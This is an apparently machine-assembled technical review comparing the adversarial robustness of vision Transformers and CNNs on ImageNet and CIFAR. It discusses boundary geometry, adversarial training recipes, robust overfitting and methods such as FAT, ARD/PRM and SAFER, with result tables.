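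A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) found that ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, a Transformer that computes attention within small windows, were right on ImageNet more often than their confidence implied. Two CNNs, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, were overconfident. Kim and colleagues had to move images further in the FGSM direction to change the Transformers' predictions than to change the CNNs', even though low confidence normally suggests a nearby decision boundary.

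They looked for the reason in the representation, the output of the network's second-to-last layer. A linear map turns the representation into class scores, so the boundary between two classes is flat in representation space. An image whose top two scores nearly tie usually lies close to that boundary. But an attacker changes pixels, and a straight line in pixel space can become a curve in representation space.

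To measure the curve, Kim and colleagues divided a straight path through pixel space into 50 equal steps and recorded the representation $z^{(n)}$ after each. With $d^{(n)} = z^{(n)} - z^{(n-1)}$ for the movement in step $n$, the turn between two steps is

$$\theta^{(n)} = \arccos\frac{d^{(n)} \cdot d^{(n+1)}}{\lVert d^{(n)}\rVert\,\lVert d^{(n+1)}\rVert}.$$

A perfectly linear network would have angles of zero. The CNNs' angles stayed small, while the Transformers' representations turned sharply in the first few steps and then moved in a nearly straight line. The pattern also appeared in a test of 1,000 other directions on ten images.

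The Transformers' images fell into two groups. Those with a small first turn moved a short distance through representation space before reaching the boundary, and those with a large first turn moved a long distance. Images with large first turns also survived a ten-step version of FGSM more often. But the attack's budgets were only 0.001 and 0.002, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The larger budget is about half of one step on a 255-step brightness scale.

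Adding random noise before the attack moved the representation out of the curved region. An FGSM direction computed at the noisy image then led almost straight to a boundary, and for Swin-T this path was usually much shorter than the one from the original image. Kim and colleagues conclude that a boundary lies near the original representation, which would explain the low confidence, and that the curve makes it hard to reach. This does not show that the image has a small margin in pixels, because the noise alone changed a typical pixel value by about 13/255 for Swin-T, and ViT-B/16 needed four times as much.

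Attention is one source of the curvature. A convolution's response to an image plus a perturbation is the sum of its responses to each, but attention multiplies tokens by one another. If $X$ holds the tokens, $P$ the change to them and $A(X) = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top$ the attention scores before scaling and the softmax, then

$$A(X+P) = A(X) + A(P) + XW_QW_K^\top P^\top + PW_QW_K^\top X^\top.$$

The last two terms depend on the image and the perturbation together. In Swin-T, self-attention layers increased the first turn by about 40° on average, but GELU, a smooth activation function, increased it by about 43°. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a CNN with GELU and the same type of normalisation as a ViT, behaved like the Transformers. The curved paths therefore come from several components, some of which a CNN can also have.

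The protection the curve gives depends on the attack. Shao and colleagues tested many undefended ImageNet models. With a perturbation budget of 0.001, Swin-T kept 33.5% accuracy under 40-step PGD and ResNet18 kept 24.9%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, Swin-T fell to 6.8% and ResNet18 to 14.3%, so AutoAttack evidently found boundaries near Swin-T's images that PGD had missed. ViT-B/16 fell only from 48.9% to 39.8%, so a weak attack cannot explain all of its advantage over ResNet18.

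Distance to the decision boundary along the FGSM direction is also a poor predictor of robustness against strong attacks. Kim and colleagues found that the small Transformer DeiT-Ti behaved like a CNN, with high confidence and a closer boundary, after learning to match the outputs of a CNN teacher. Yet in Shao and colleagues' tests, a DeiT-Ti with such a teacher had 31.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, compared with 23.4% for the version without one.

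Kim and colleagues studied only undefended models, so it is still unknown whether adversarial training straightens these paths. They also tracked Swin-T through ordinary training. The loss on images in curved regions hardly fell after the first 30 epochs, and the curvature around those images increased.

### Two-dimensional maps of the decision regions

Mahmood and colleagues drew maps of the regions that undefended models assign to each class, which they published in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*. Each map starts from a single image $I$ and colours the points

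$$I' = I + x\,g + y\,r$$

by predicted class. Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $r$ is random noise perpendicular to it, so moving along the $x$ axis resembles an FGSM attack with an ever larger step. On the CIFAR-10 maps, the ResNets have only a small patch of the correct class around the original image. The ViTs' correct region extends along the whole noise axis, but moving along the gradient leads into another class.

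A flat slice through a space with thousands of dimensions can miss the nearest decision boundary. For example, the ImageNet map of BiT-M-R152x4, a very large pretrained CNN, is a single colour and so shows no boundary, but PGD and APGD both reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0%.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) averaged boundary distances over many images instead of mapping the boundary around one. Transformers had larger distances than CNNs along random directions but similar distances along the gradient. This agrees with the maps but fits less well with the results of Kim and colleagues, who found larger distances along the FGSM direction too. Differences in the models or in how the two papers computed the direction could explain the discrepancy.

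ViT and CNN boundaries also seem to lie in different places. On CIFAR-10, perturbations that Mahmood and colleagues made against a pretrained CNN, BiT-M-R50x1, fooled ViT-L/16 only 5.7% of the time, while perturbations made against the ViT fooled the CNN 42.5% of the time. Boundary measurements from CNNs may therefore not apply to ViTs, although perturbations also transferred poorly between the BiT models and ordinary ResNets, which are all CNNs.

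### Fine detail and convolutional blocks

The boundaries may differ partly because the architectures use different features. Shao and colleagues split PGD perturbations by frequency with a discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as edges. They then added only one part of each perturbation to the image.

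ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy against the high-frequency part of adversarial perturbations with a budget of 0.01, while a CNN, ResNet50-32x4d, kept 3.3%. Their accuracies against the low-frequency part were close, at 55.8% and 59.0% respectively. ViTs therefore seem to rely less than CNNs on fine detail that an attacker can easily overwrite. But the perturbations were filtered after they were generated, so the test does not show how well either model would resist an attack optimised within one frequency range.

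Shao and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16-Res, in which a CNN processes the image and passes its output to the Transformer. The table shows the accuracy of these undefended ImageNet models on clean images and under AutoAttack.

| Budget | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16-Res | ResNet50-32x4d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 75.7% | 84.0% | 77.6% |
| 0.001 (0.26/255) | 39.8% | 27.7% | 13.2% |
| 0.003 (0.77/255) | 5.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
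| 0.005 (1.3/255) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 (2.6/255) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The convolutional blocks raised clean accuracy by 8.3 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.1 points at the smallest perturbation budget. The hybrid retained only 7.3% accuracy against high-frequency perturbations of size 0.01. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added blocks learn fine patterns that help on clean images but are easy to attack, much like the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

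This trade-off is between public checkpoints with different training histories, with no defence involved, and it isn't strict. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, had 76.7% clean accuracy and 59.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.001, both higher than those of the plain ViT-B/16.

### The dispute over undefended ViTs

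*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) describes two camps, one claiming that Transformers resist attacks better than CNNs and the other that both are equally vulnerable. Different perturbation budgets explain part of the disagreement, as the margins in the table above roughly show. Up to about half of the images that ViT-B/16 classifies correctly have margins above 0.001, compared with at most a sixth of those the CNN classifies correctly. Hardly any margins in either model exceed 0.005, which is less than a tenth of the perturbation that Mahmood and colleagues allowed.

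Even at one small perturbation budget, whether ViTs or ResNets are more robust can depend on the attack and the training data. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, allowed changes of one brightness step. Among models trained only on the standard ImageNet set, ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. With pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k, ResNets did better under FGSM and ViTs did better under PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest a likely reason: the ViT's first layer processes a whole patch at once, so FGSM's single gradient is coordinated over a larger area. Taking several steps, as PGD does, removes this disadvantage for ViTs. The study did not use AutoAttack, under which the ViTs' lead might shrink as Swin-T's did.

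Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fair comparison. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) trained both architectures with a common setup and found that Transformers had no advantage against adversarial perturbations or patches. According to a summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), it compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, using attacks that included PGD and AutoAttack. CNNs matched the Transformers' adversarial robustness once they used the Transformers' training recipe. Transformers still did better on unattacked images that differed from the training data, such as corrupted photographs, which the 2021 paper attributes to self-attention.

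Shao and colleagues object that a shared setup may suit one architecture better than the other, so they compared models that their designers had tuned separately. That is reasonable for comparing the models people actually use, but the controlled comparison is better evidence on whether attention itself moves the boundary further away, and it showed no such effect.

### Friendly adversarial training

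The clearest results for ViTs before and after adversarial training are accuracies. Mahmood and colleagues used friendly adversarial training (FAT), which limits how far the training examples cross the decision boundary. Standard adversarial training takes every PGD step, even after the model misclassifies the image. FAT allows only $\tau$ more steps after that point. For example, if the model first misclassifies the image after step 3 and $\tau = 1$, the attack takes a fourth step and stops, provided the image is still misclassified. With $\tau = 0$, the example stays just across the boundary. FAT becomes standard adversarial training when $\tau$ equals the full number of steps.

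The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under APGD, both in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy again covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset and model | Undefended | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 | 98.6 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 1.5 | 93.2 / 5.9 | 90.8 / 13.9 | 78.9 / 29.4 |
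| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 98.9 / 0.0 | 95.9 / 4.1 | 93.8 / 13.7 | 93.8 / 5.4 | 73.3 / 33.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 | 99.1 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 15.4 | 94.2 / 19.6 | 92.4 / 21.8 | 85.3 / 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 93.2 / 0.0 | 90.3 / 27.0 | 88.0 / 34.4 | 86.4 / 37.8 | 79.9 / 44.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 91.7 / 0.0 | 87.6 / 1.2 | 81.3 / 2.9 | 76.1 / 5.4 | 58.6 / 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 87.5 / 0.3 | 82.0 / 4.8 | 77.0 / 8.4 | 54.2 / 16.1 |
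| CIFAR-100, ViT-L/16 | 94.0 / 0.0 | 87.7 / 5.2 | 83.0 / 6.7 | 80.0 / 9.7 | 64.1 / 15.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 74.2 / 0.0 | 70.8 / 6.8 | 66.8 / 10.7 | 61.8 / 17.6 | 55.0 / 27.2 |

Letting the examples go further past the decision boundary lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy in almost every case. For ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10, going from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 10$ raises natural error by 8.9 points and lowers boundary error by about 19 points, measured over all test images. The exception is ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 at $\tau = 2$, where accuracy under FGSM jumped to 62.3% while accuracy under APGD fell, which looks like overfitting to weak attacks.

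*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* describes the ViTs under FAT as similar in robustness to the ResNet, but the ResNet scores higher under APGD in every column with a defence. At $\tau = 1$ on CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 scores 47.0% under PGD and ResNet-164 scores 56.2%, and the gap widens under APGD. The ViT has higher clean accuracy, so it lost less accuracy than the ResNet but was also less robust.

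These results fit the idea that training on examples far across the boundary moves it too far and leaves excess margin. But a larger $\tau$ also means larger perturbations and harder training examples, so the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the others.

Shao and colleagues provide a second baseline, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They adapted a pretrained ViT-B/16 to 4 × 4 pixel patches, called it ViT-B/4, and trained every model for only 20 epochs.

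| Model | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 77.3% | 44.4% |
| PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 77.6% | 44.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial | 80.3% | 48.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 81.6% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/4 | Standard adversarial | 85.9% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/4 | TRADES | 85.0% | 49.2% |

The ViT matches the larger CNN on robustness, and its clean accuracy is three to six points higher. The short training probably helped the ViT because it started with features from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues' own TRADES-trained WRN-34-10 is more robust than the ViT and about as accurate on clean images, so the ViT's lead here may come more from its ImageNet features than from its architecture.

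### What before-and-after measurements show in CNNs

Accuracy at one perturbation budget measures how many images lie within that distance of the decision boundary, but not how far away the others are. Mickisch and colleagues measured distances to the boundary in CNNs and found that adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations also increased the ℓ2 distance between the images and the boundary.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, studied CIFAR-10 images that remain vulnerable after training. They randomly changed each of an image's 3,072 values by plus or minus 8/255, then counted how many of those changes an attacker had to choose to cause an error. An undefended ResNet-18 needed about 57 on average, and an adversarially trained one needed 277. Adversarial training therefore removed many harmful perturbations even around images that it failed to make safe.

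A model's margins can grow without becoming larger than necessary. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the decision boundary in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In one adversarially trained ResNet-18, the average ℓ∞ distance was smaller than the training budget. If some of that network's images had larger margins than necessary, many others must have had margins that were too small. The same could be true of a ViT whose robust accuracy is only 20 or 30%, and measuring its margins image by image would show whether it is.

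## How much of the loss comes from the training recipe

A ViT can also lose accuracy under adversarial training because it was trained poorly. If so, a better recipe should raise both clean and robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The table shows four ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The first two come from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The third comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which also lists the fourth, an earlier model by Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal.

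| Recipe | Epochs of adversarial training | Attack steps | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 5 | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Weaker attack at the start | 10 | 5 | 69.1% | 34.6% |
| Clean pretrained weights, heavy augmentation | 50 | 2 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Long training, heavy augmentation | 300 | 2 | 76.6% | 53.5% |

The models share the same architecture and perturbation budget, yet their clean accuracy differs by 14 points and their robust accuracy by 25. Some of this difference comes from the amount of computation used in training. If each attack step and each weight update counts as one pass, training took 60 passes per image for the first two models, 150 for the third and 900 for the fourth. AdvXL, a later project, scales up further, with much larger models and datasets.

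*Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues) reports 79.9% clean accuracy for an undefended ViT-B/16. The model in the first row scores 17.6 points lower, and the model in the last row 3.3 points lower. But undefended accuracy also depends on the training recipe. In the same comparison, a ViT-B/16 trained without heavy augmentation scored 72.8%, less than the adversarially trained model in the third row. The size of the loss therefore means little unless both models were trained well.

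### A weaker attack at the start

Mo and colleagues first tested ordinary training settings on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Without pretraining, a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Starting from weights trained normally on ImageNet raised its robust accuracy on test images by about 16 points.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, raised ViT-B from chance (10% clean and robust accuracy) to 85.5% clean and 48.3% robust. Without clipping, the gradients exploded at the start of training. The accuracy of two ResNets hardly changed when Mo and colleagues added clipping. Replacing AdamW, the usual optimiser for ViTs, with plain stochastic gradient descent under the same learning-rate schedule also raised ViT-B's accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 80.8% clean and 46.8% robust to 83.2% and 49.1%.

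They then made two changes to the attack used in training. The first, attention random dropping (ARD), alters its gradient. Because $z' = \mathcal{A}(z) + z$ for an attention block $\mathcal{A}$, the gradient flows back along two routes, one through the attention and one around it. ARD multiplies the first by a random switch $u$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'}\left(u\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{A}}{\partial z} + 1\right)$$

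The switch is drawn separately for each block and is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model still uses all its attention to classify the image. The probability $p$ starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 over several warm-up epochs, after which the attack is ordinary PGD. While $p$ is high, the attack's estimate of which pixels matter is poor, and its adversarial examples are weak.

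In a ViT that classifies from the class token, the attacks can be very weak. The class token receives information from the patches only through attention, so if all 12 switches in a ViT-B are 0, no gradient reaches the pixels and the attack can't improve on the random noise it started from. At $p = 0.9$, this should happen about 28% of the time, since $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$.

The second change, perturbation random masking (PRM), resets the perturbation to zero on a random share $k$ of the patches before each PGD step, and $k$ also falls from 1 to 0 during the warm-up. With 196 patches and $k = 0.5$, PRM resets the perturbation on 98 patches at every step. With $k = 1$ it resets all of them, so no pixel value ends up more than one step from the original. In the ImageNet experiments one step was 2/255, half the budget.

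On ImageNet, the two changes together raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.81% to 34.62%. Its clean accuracy is still 10.8 points below the undefended 79.9%, though that figure comes from a different paper and recipe. Swin-B had already reached 73.3% clean and 37.9% robust accuracy with standard training, and it gained only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

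The results on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. ViT-B gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.0 point of robust accuracy. ConViT-B, a ViT with a soft preference for nearby patches, rose from 61.5% to 85.8% in clean accuracy and from 34.2% to 49.3% in robust accuracy. The largest gains came where standard training had done worst, so ARD and PRM seem mainly to help when training would otherwise go badly. Mo and colleagues compared them with training that used a full-strength attack from the first epoch, so it is unclear whether targeting attention gradients and patches matters in itself or whether any way of weakening the attack at the start would have worked.

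### Why heavy augmentation can hurt

Debenedetti and colleagues used a simpler weak start, raising the perturbation budget linearly over the first epochs. They worked mostly with XCiT, a ViT variant whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. For the smallest model, with 3 million parameters and trained on 100 ImageNet classes, a 20-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy from 48.5% to 56.1% and robust accuracy under APGD from 30.5% to 34.9%.

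Their main finding is that the small XCiT gained both clean and robust accuracy when it was adversarially trained without heavy data augmentation. Augmentation alters the training images at random so that the model sees more variety, and ViTs normally need a lot of it because they have no built-in locality. The usual recipe combines four methods: MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. Debenedetti and colleagues tried all 16 combinations in adversarial training, always keeping basic crops, flips and colour changes. The small XCiT had 56.6% clean and 35.4% robust accuracy with all four methods, compared with 66.8% and 39.2% with none.

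They then added their changes one at a time to XCiT-S12, a model with 26 million parameters, on all of ImageNet at 4/255. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Recipe | Clean | AutoAttack | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | 42.98% |
| + budget warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% | 42.62% |
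| + light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% | 32.92% |
| + ten times the weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% | 30.56% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, unlike in the small experiment. Here the usual recipe had reduced robustness, and nearly all of the improvement came from lower boundary error. Anyone who compared XCiT-S12 trained with the usual recipe to a ResNet-50, which had 35.5% robust accuracy, would have concluded that this ViT was unsuited to adversarial training.

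Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already regularises the model strongly. The network has to classify every allowed perturbation of a training image correctly, and they suggest that doing this for heavily altered images uses capacity without helping it much on new images. They also found that attacks with only a few steps succeeded more often during training with the light recipe, so the model trained on stronger adversarial examples. Neither explanation is specific to attention, and ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, failed to train at all with heavy augmentation but reached 71.6% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy with the light recipe.

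For undefended models the light recipe is worse. It lowered XCiT-S12 from 80.5% to 79.0%, so a fair estimate of the loss should use each model's own best recipe. In a separate set of runs, Debenedetti and colleagues trained three sizes without a defence for comparison:

| Model | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Loss | Defended, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.36% | 72.34% | 8.0 points | 41.78% |
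| XCiT-M12 | 81.71% | 74.04% | 7.7 points | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | 82.65% | 73.76% | 8.9 points | 47.60% |

The largest model needed a stronger attack in training. When trained with one attack step, it reached only 43.8% robust accuracy, below the medium model, although it had scored higher than the medium model against ten-step PGD. Training with a second step raised its robust accuracy by 3.8 points.

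### Starting from clean pretrained weights

Singh and colleagues were able to keep heavy augmentation by starting adversarial training from a model already trained on the same ImageNet images without attacks. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, both in per cent. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | ViT-S | ViT-S with convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T |
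|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 61.5 / 31.8 | 62.8 / 34.4 | 64.0 / 37.1 |
| + clean pretrained weights | 66.8 / 39.1 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 69.4 / 41.6 |
| + heavy augmentation | 65.2 / 39.2 | 69.9 / 44.0 | 71.0 / 46.5 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 69.2 / 44.0 | 72.5 / 48.1 | 72.4 / 48.6 |

Starting adversarial training from weights trained on clean images raised both clean and robust accuracy in every model, by 5.3 and 7.3 points respectively for ViT-S. The starting model has almost no robustness, but it already classifies clean images well, which makes the first stage of adversarial training easier. The gain doesn't come from extra data, and weights pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k were no better.

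The evidence for heavy augmentation is much stronger for the CNN than for the ViTs. ConvNeXt failed to train with it from random weights, but gained 4.9 points of robust accuracy when training started from clean weights. Starting from clean weights made heavy augmentation nearly harmless for ViTs, but ViT-S gained only 0.1 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy. ViT-S improved when trained for 300 epochs, and Singh and colleagues conclude that ViTs need longer training to benefit from the augmentation. But they did not train a ViT for 300 epochs with light augmentation, so the improvement could come from the extra epochs alone.

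The two groups also disagree about weight decay. A value of 0.5 raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-S12 by 3 points but lowered that of the ViT-S with a convolutional stem from 44.0% to 37.2%. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed that strong weight decay helped because they had removed the heavy augmentation. If they are right, combining the two would over-regularise the model, which would explain the conflict.

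### The convolutional stem

In the convolutional stem, four 3 × 3 convolutions replace the linear map that turns patches into tokens. Each convolution halves the width and height, so an image 224 pixels a side shrinks to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, as many as before, and the rest of the Transformer stays the same. In ViT-S the stem adds 3.3% to the parameters and 8.1% to the arithmetic.

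With the full recipe, the stem raised ViT-S from 69.2% to 72.5% clean accuracy and from 44.0% to 48.1% robust accuracy. Part of this gain could come from extra training, because Singh and colleagues gave the stem models 100 more epochs of clean training to fit the new layers. But the stem also added 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points of robust accuracy in models that started from random weights, which had no such advantage.

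Shao and colleagues had found the opposite in undefended models, where adding convolutional blocks in front of a ViT raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. A plausible reason for the difference is that adversarial training also shapes the convolutional filters, discouraging them from relying on fine patterns that are easy to attack. The convolutional stem also helped against attacks not used in training, raising robust accuracy from 37.5% to 50.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

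Before adversarial training, the small models with a stem had a clean accuracy of 79.2% to 80.9%, so ViT-S with a stem lost roughly 7 to 8 points. Without the stem, it lost about 11 points. A ViT-B with a stem reached 76.3% clean and 54.7% robust accuracy after 250 epochs of adversarial training. The medium and large stem models had a clean accuracy of 81.6% to 82.6% without adversarial training, so the loss at this size was 5 to 6 points.

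Enlarging the test images from 224 to 288 pixels a side, without retraining, raised the accuracy of the ViT-S with a stem a little further, to 73.7% clean and 49.3% robust. Singh and colleagues had reason to expect robust accuracy to fall, because larger images give the attacker more pixels to change. Undefended models can also gain from larger images, so using them does not necessarily narrow the gap between undefended and robust models.

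### Robust overfitting

Longer training helped Singh and colleagues, but Mo and colleagues found that training for 80 epochs instead of 40 on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette did not improve results and may have worsened them. Robust overfitting may explain the difference. This happens when further adversarial training keeps improving a model's resistance to attacks on its training images, but its robust accuracy on new images stops rising and then falls. CIFAR-10 has far fewer training images than ImageNet, so a ViT can memorise it much sooner.

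The simplest remedy is to save the model at intervals and keep the version that resists attacks best on held-out images, as Debenedetti et al. and Singh et al. both do. This avoids the late decline in robustness but does not remove any earlier gap between robustness on training images and on test images.

Gopal, Yang and colleagues, in *SAFER*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, try to reduce the overfitting itself. They start from a theorem behind sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which bounds the gap between training and test loss by how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. A model in a flat region of the loss should therefore do better on new images. SAFER estimates this sharpness separately for each layer. If $w_i$ are the weights of layer $i$ and $L_{adv}$ is the loss under attack, then

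$$\gamma_i = \sum_x \max_{\lVert e\rVert_2 \le \rho} \big[L_{adv}(w_i + e, x) - L_{adv}(w_i, x)\big] \approx \rho \sum_x \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{adv}(w_i, x)}{\partial w_i}\right\rVert_2.$$

The approximation holds for small changes, where the loss rises fastest along its gradient. One backward pass on a batch of adversarial examples gives the value for every layer.

After some epochs of standard adversarial training, SAFER picks about 5% of the layers, the sharpest ones, and freezes the rest. It then trains the chosen layers with SAM, which for each batch moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Every ten epochs, SAFER measures every layer's sharpness again, because new layers may have become sharp.

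The simplified measure is the length of a gradient, so it measures how steep the loss is at the current weights, which is not quite the same as how sharply it curves. It is still useful for choosing which layers to fine-tune. When Gopal and colleagues fine-tuned random layers of a ViT-S on CIFAR-10 instead, clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 80.2% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.1% to 46.2%.

The next table compares methods for ViT-B, with clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy in per cent.

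| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.2 / 49.1 | 55.2 / 24.5 | 93.4 / 67.0 |
| SAM on all layers | 84.5 / 51.8 | 57.2 / 26.4 | 94.6 / 68.1 |
| ARD and PRM | 84.9 / 50.0 | 59.8 / 27.1 | 95.0 / 69.6 |
| SAFER | 86.1 / 53.5 | 61.6 / 29.9 | 97.7 / 70.3 |

SAFER has the best figures on both measures throughout, but the comparison may favour it slightly. Gopal and colleagues give their budget as 0.03, or 7.7/255, while several of their CIFAR-10 baselines are identical to the results that Mo and colleagues obtained at 8/255. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, SAFER reaches 71.95% against 52.98% for standard training, a lead of 19 points. Under AutoAttack the lead is only 4.5 points, so PGD evidently misses many adversarial examples for the SAFER model. Gopal and colleagues cite transferred attacks as evidence that there is no gradient masking,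 but the AutoAttack figures are still more reliable.

The closest undefended model for comparison is Mahmood and colleagues' ViT-B/16, which was trained differently and scored 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 92.8% on CIFAR-100. SAFER's clean accuracy is about 13 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 31 points lower on CIFAR-100. SAFER recovers 3 of the roughly 16 points that standard adversarial training lost on CIFAR-10. It also works with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Gopal and colleagues did not test it on the full ImageNet.

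### Adversarial training that raises clean accuracy

Herrmann and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of their ViT-B/16 from 79.92%, for the undefended model, to 81.71%. But they state that adversarial robustness is not their concern. They use attacks as data augmentation to help the model handle distribution shift, where test images differ from the training data but have not been attacked.

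Each training step uses both the clean image and an attacked copy, with a separate loss term for each. The attack, called a pyramid, adds perturbations at three scales. It can shift all the pixels in a 32 × 32 block together by up to 120/255, those in a 16 × 16 block by up to 60/255, and single pixels by up to 6/255. The large shifts resemble changes in brightness, which leave the object recognisable. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 47.7% on ImageNet-Rendition, which contains drawings and other renderings of ImageNet objects, and from 29.1% to 36.8% on sketches.

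The gain in clean accuracy depends on how dropout is applied during training. ViTs often train with dropout and with stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Herrmann and colleagues switch off the same parts of the network for the clean image and its attacked copy. When they applied no dropout to the attacked copy, the trade-off between clean and shifted images returned: clean accuracy fell to 79.4%, just below the undefended model, while accuracy on renderings rose to 52.3%.

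Augmentation also affected the outcome, as it had for XCiT. Training with ordinary pixel attacks lowered the clean accuracy of the small ViT-Ti/16 from 64.3% to 62.8% when random distortions were strong, but raised it from 63.6% to 64.7% when they were weaker.

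## Results across datasets, model sizes and amounts of training data

The ViT-B/16 models in the previous section lost 3 to 18 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, depending on how researchers trained them. The dataset, model size and number of training images also affect this loss, but their effects are hard to separate because researchers usually train the largest ViTs on the most images and for the longest time. A larger model can have higher clean and robust accuracy than a smaller one and still lose as much clean accuracy, because its undefended version would be more accurate too.

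The table below collects results from five groups. For CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, Lee, Kim and Ro trained ViTs with TRADES after pretraining on ImageNet (*Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, 2023). Wu, Song and colleagues added images from a diffusion model, which generates new pictures resembling its training data (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, AAAI 2025). The one CNN comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). On ImageNet, the XCiT models come from Debenedetti and colleagues, and the ViTs come from Wang, Li and colleagues, whose method is called AdvXL (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024).

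Accuracies are in per cent. An asterisk marks an undefended ViT with the same size letter that Mahmood and colleagues trained with a different recipe, so it is only a rough guide to the loss in clean accuracy. A dash means no suitable undefended figure is available.

| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Extra data | ε | Attack | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
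| CIFAR-10 | ViT-S/16 | 22M | ImageNet pretraining | 8/255 | AutoAttack | – | 85.0 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 86M | ImageNet pretraining | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 98.9* | 85.3 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 85M | 50M generated images | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 98.9* | 94.9 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M generated images | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 99.1* | 95.8 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 (CNN) | over 316M | 300M generated images | 8/255 | AutoAttack | – | 93.7 | 73.7 |
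| CIFAR-100 | ViT-S/16 | 22M | ImageNet pretraining | 8/255 | AutoAttack | – | 59.5 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 86M | ImageNet pretraining | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 92.8* | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 85M | 50M generated images | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 92.8* | 77.9 | 42.7 |
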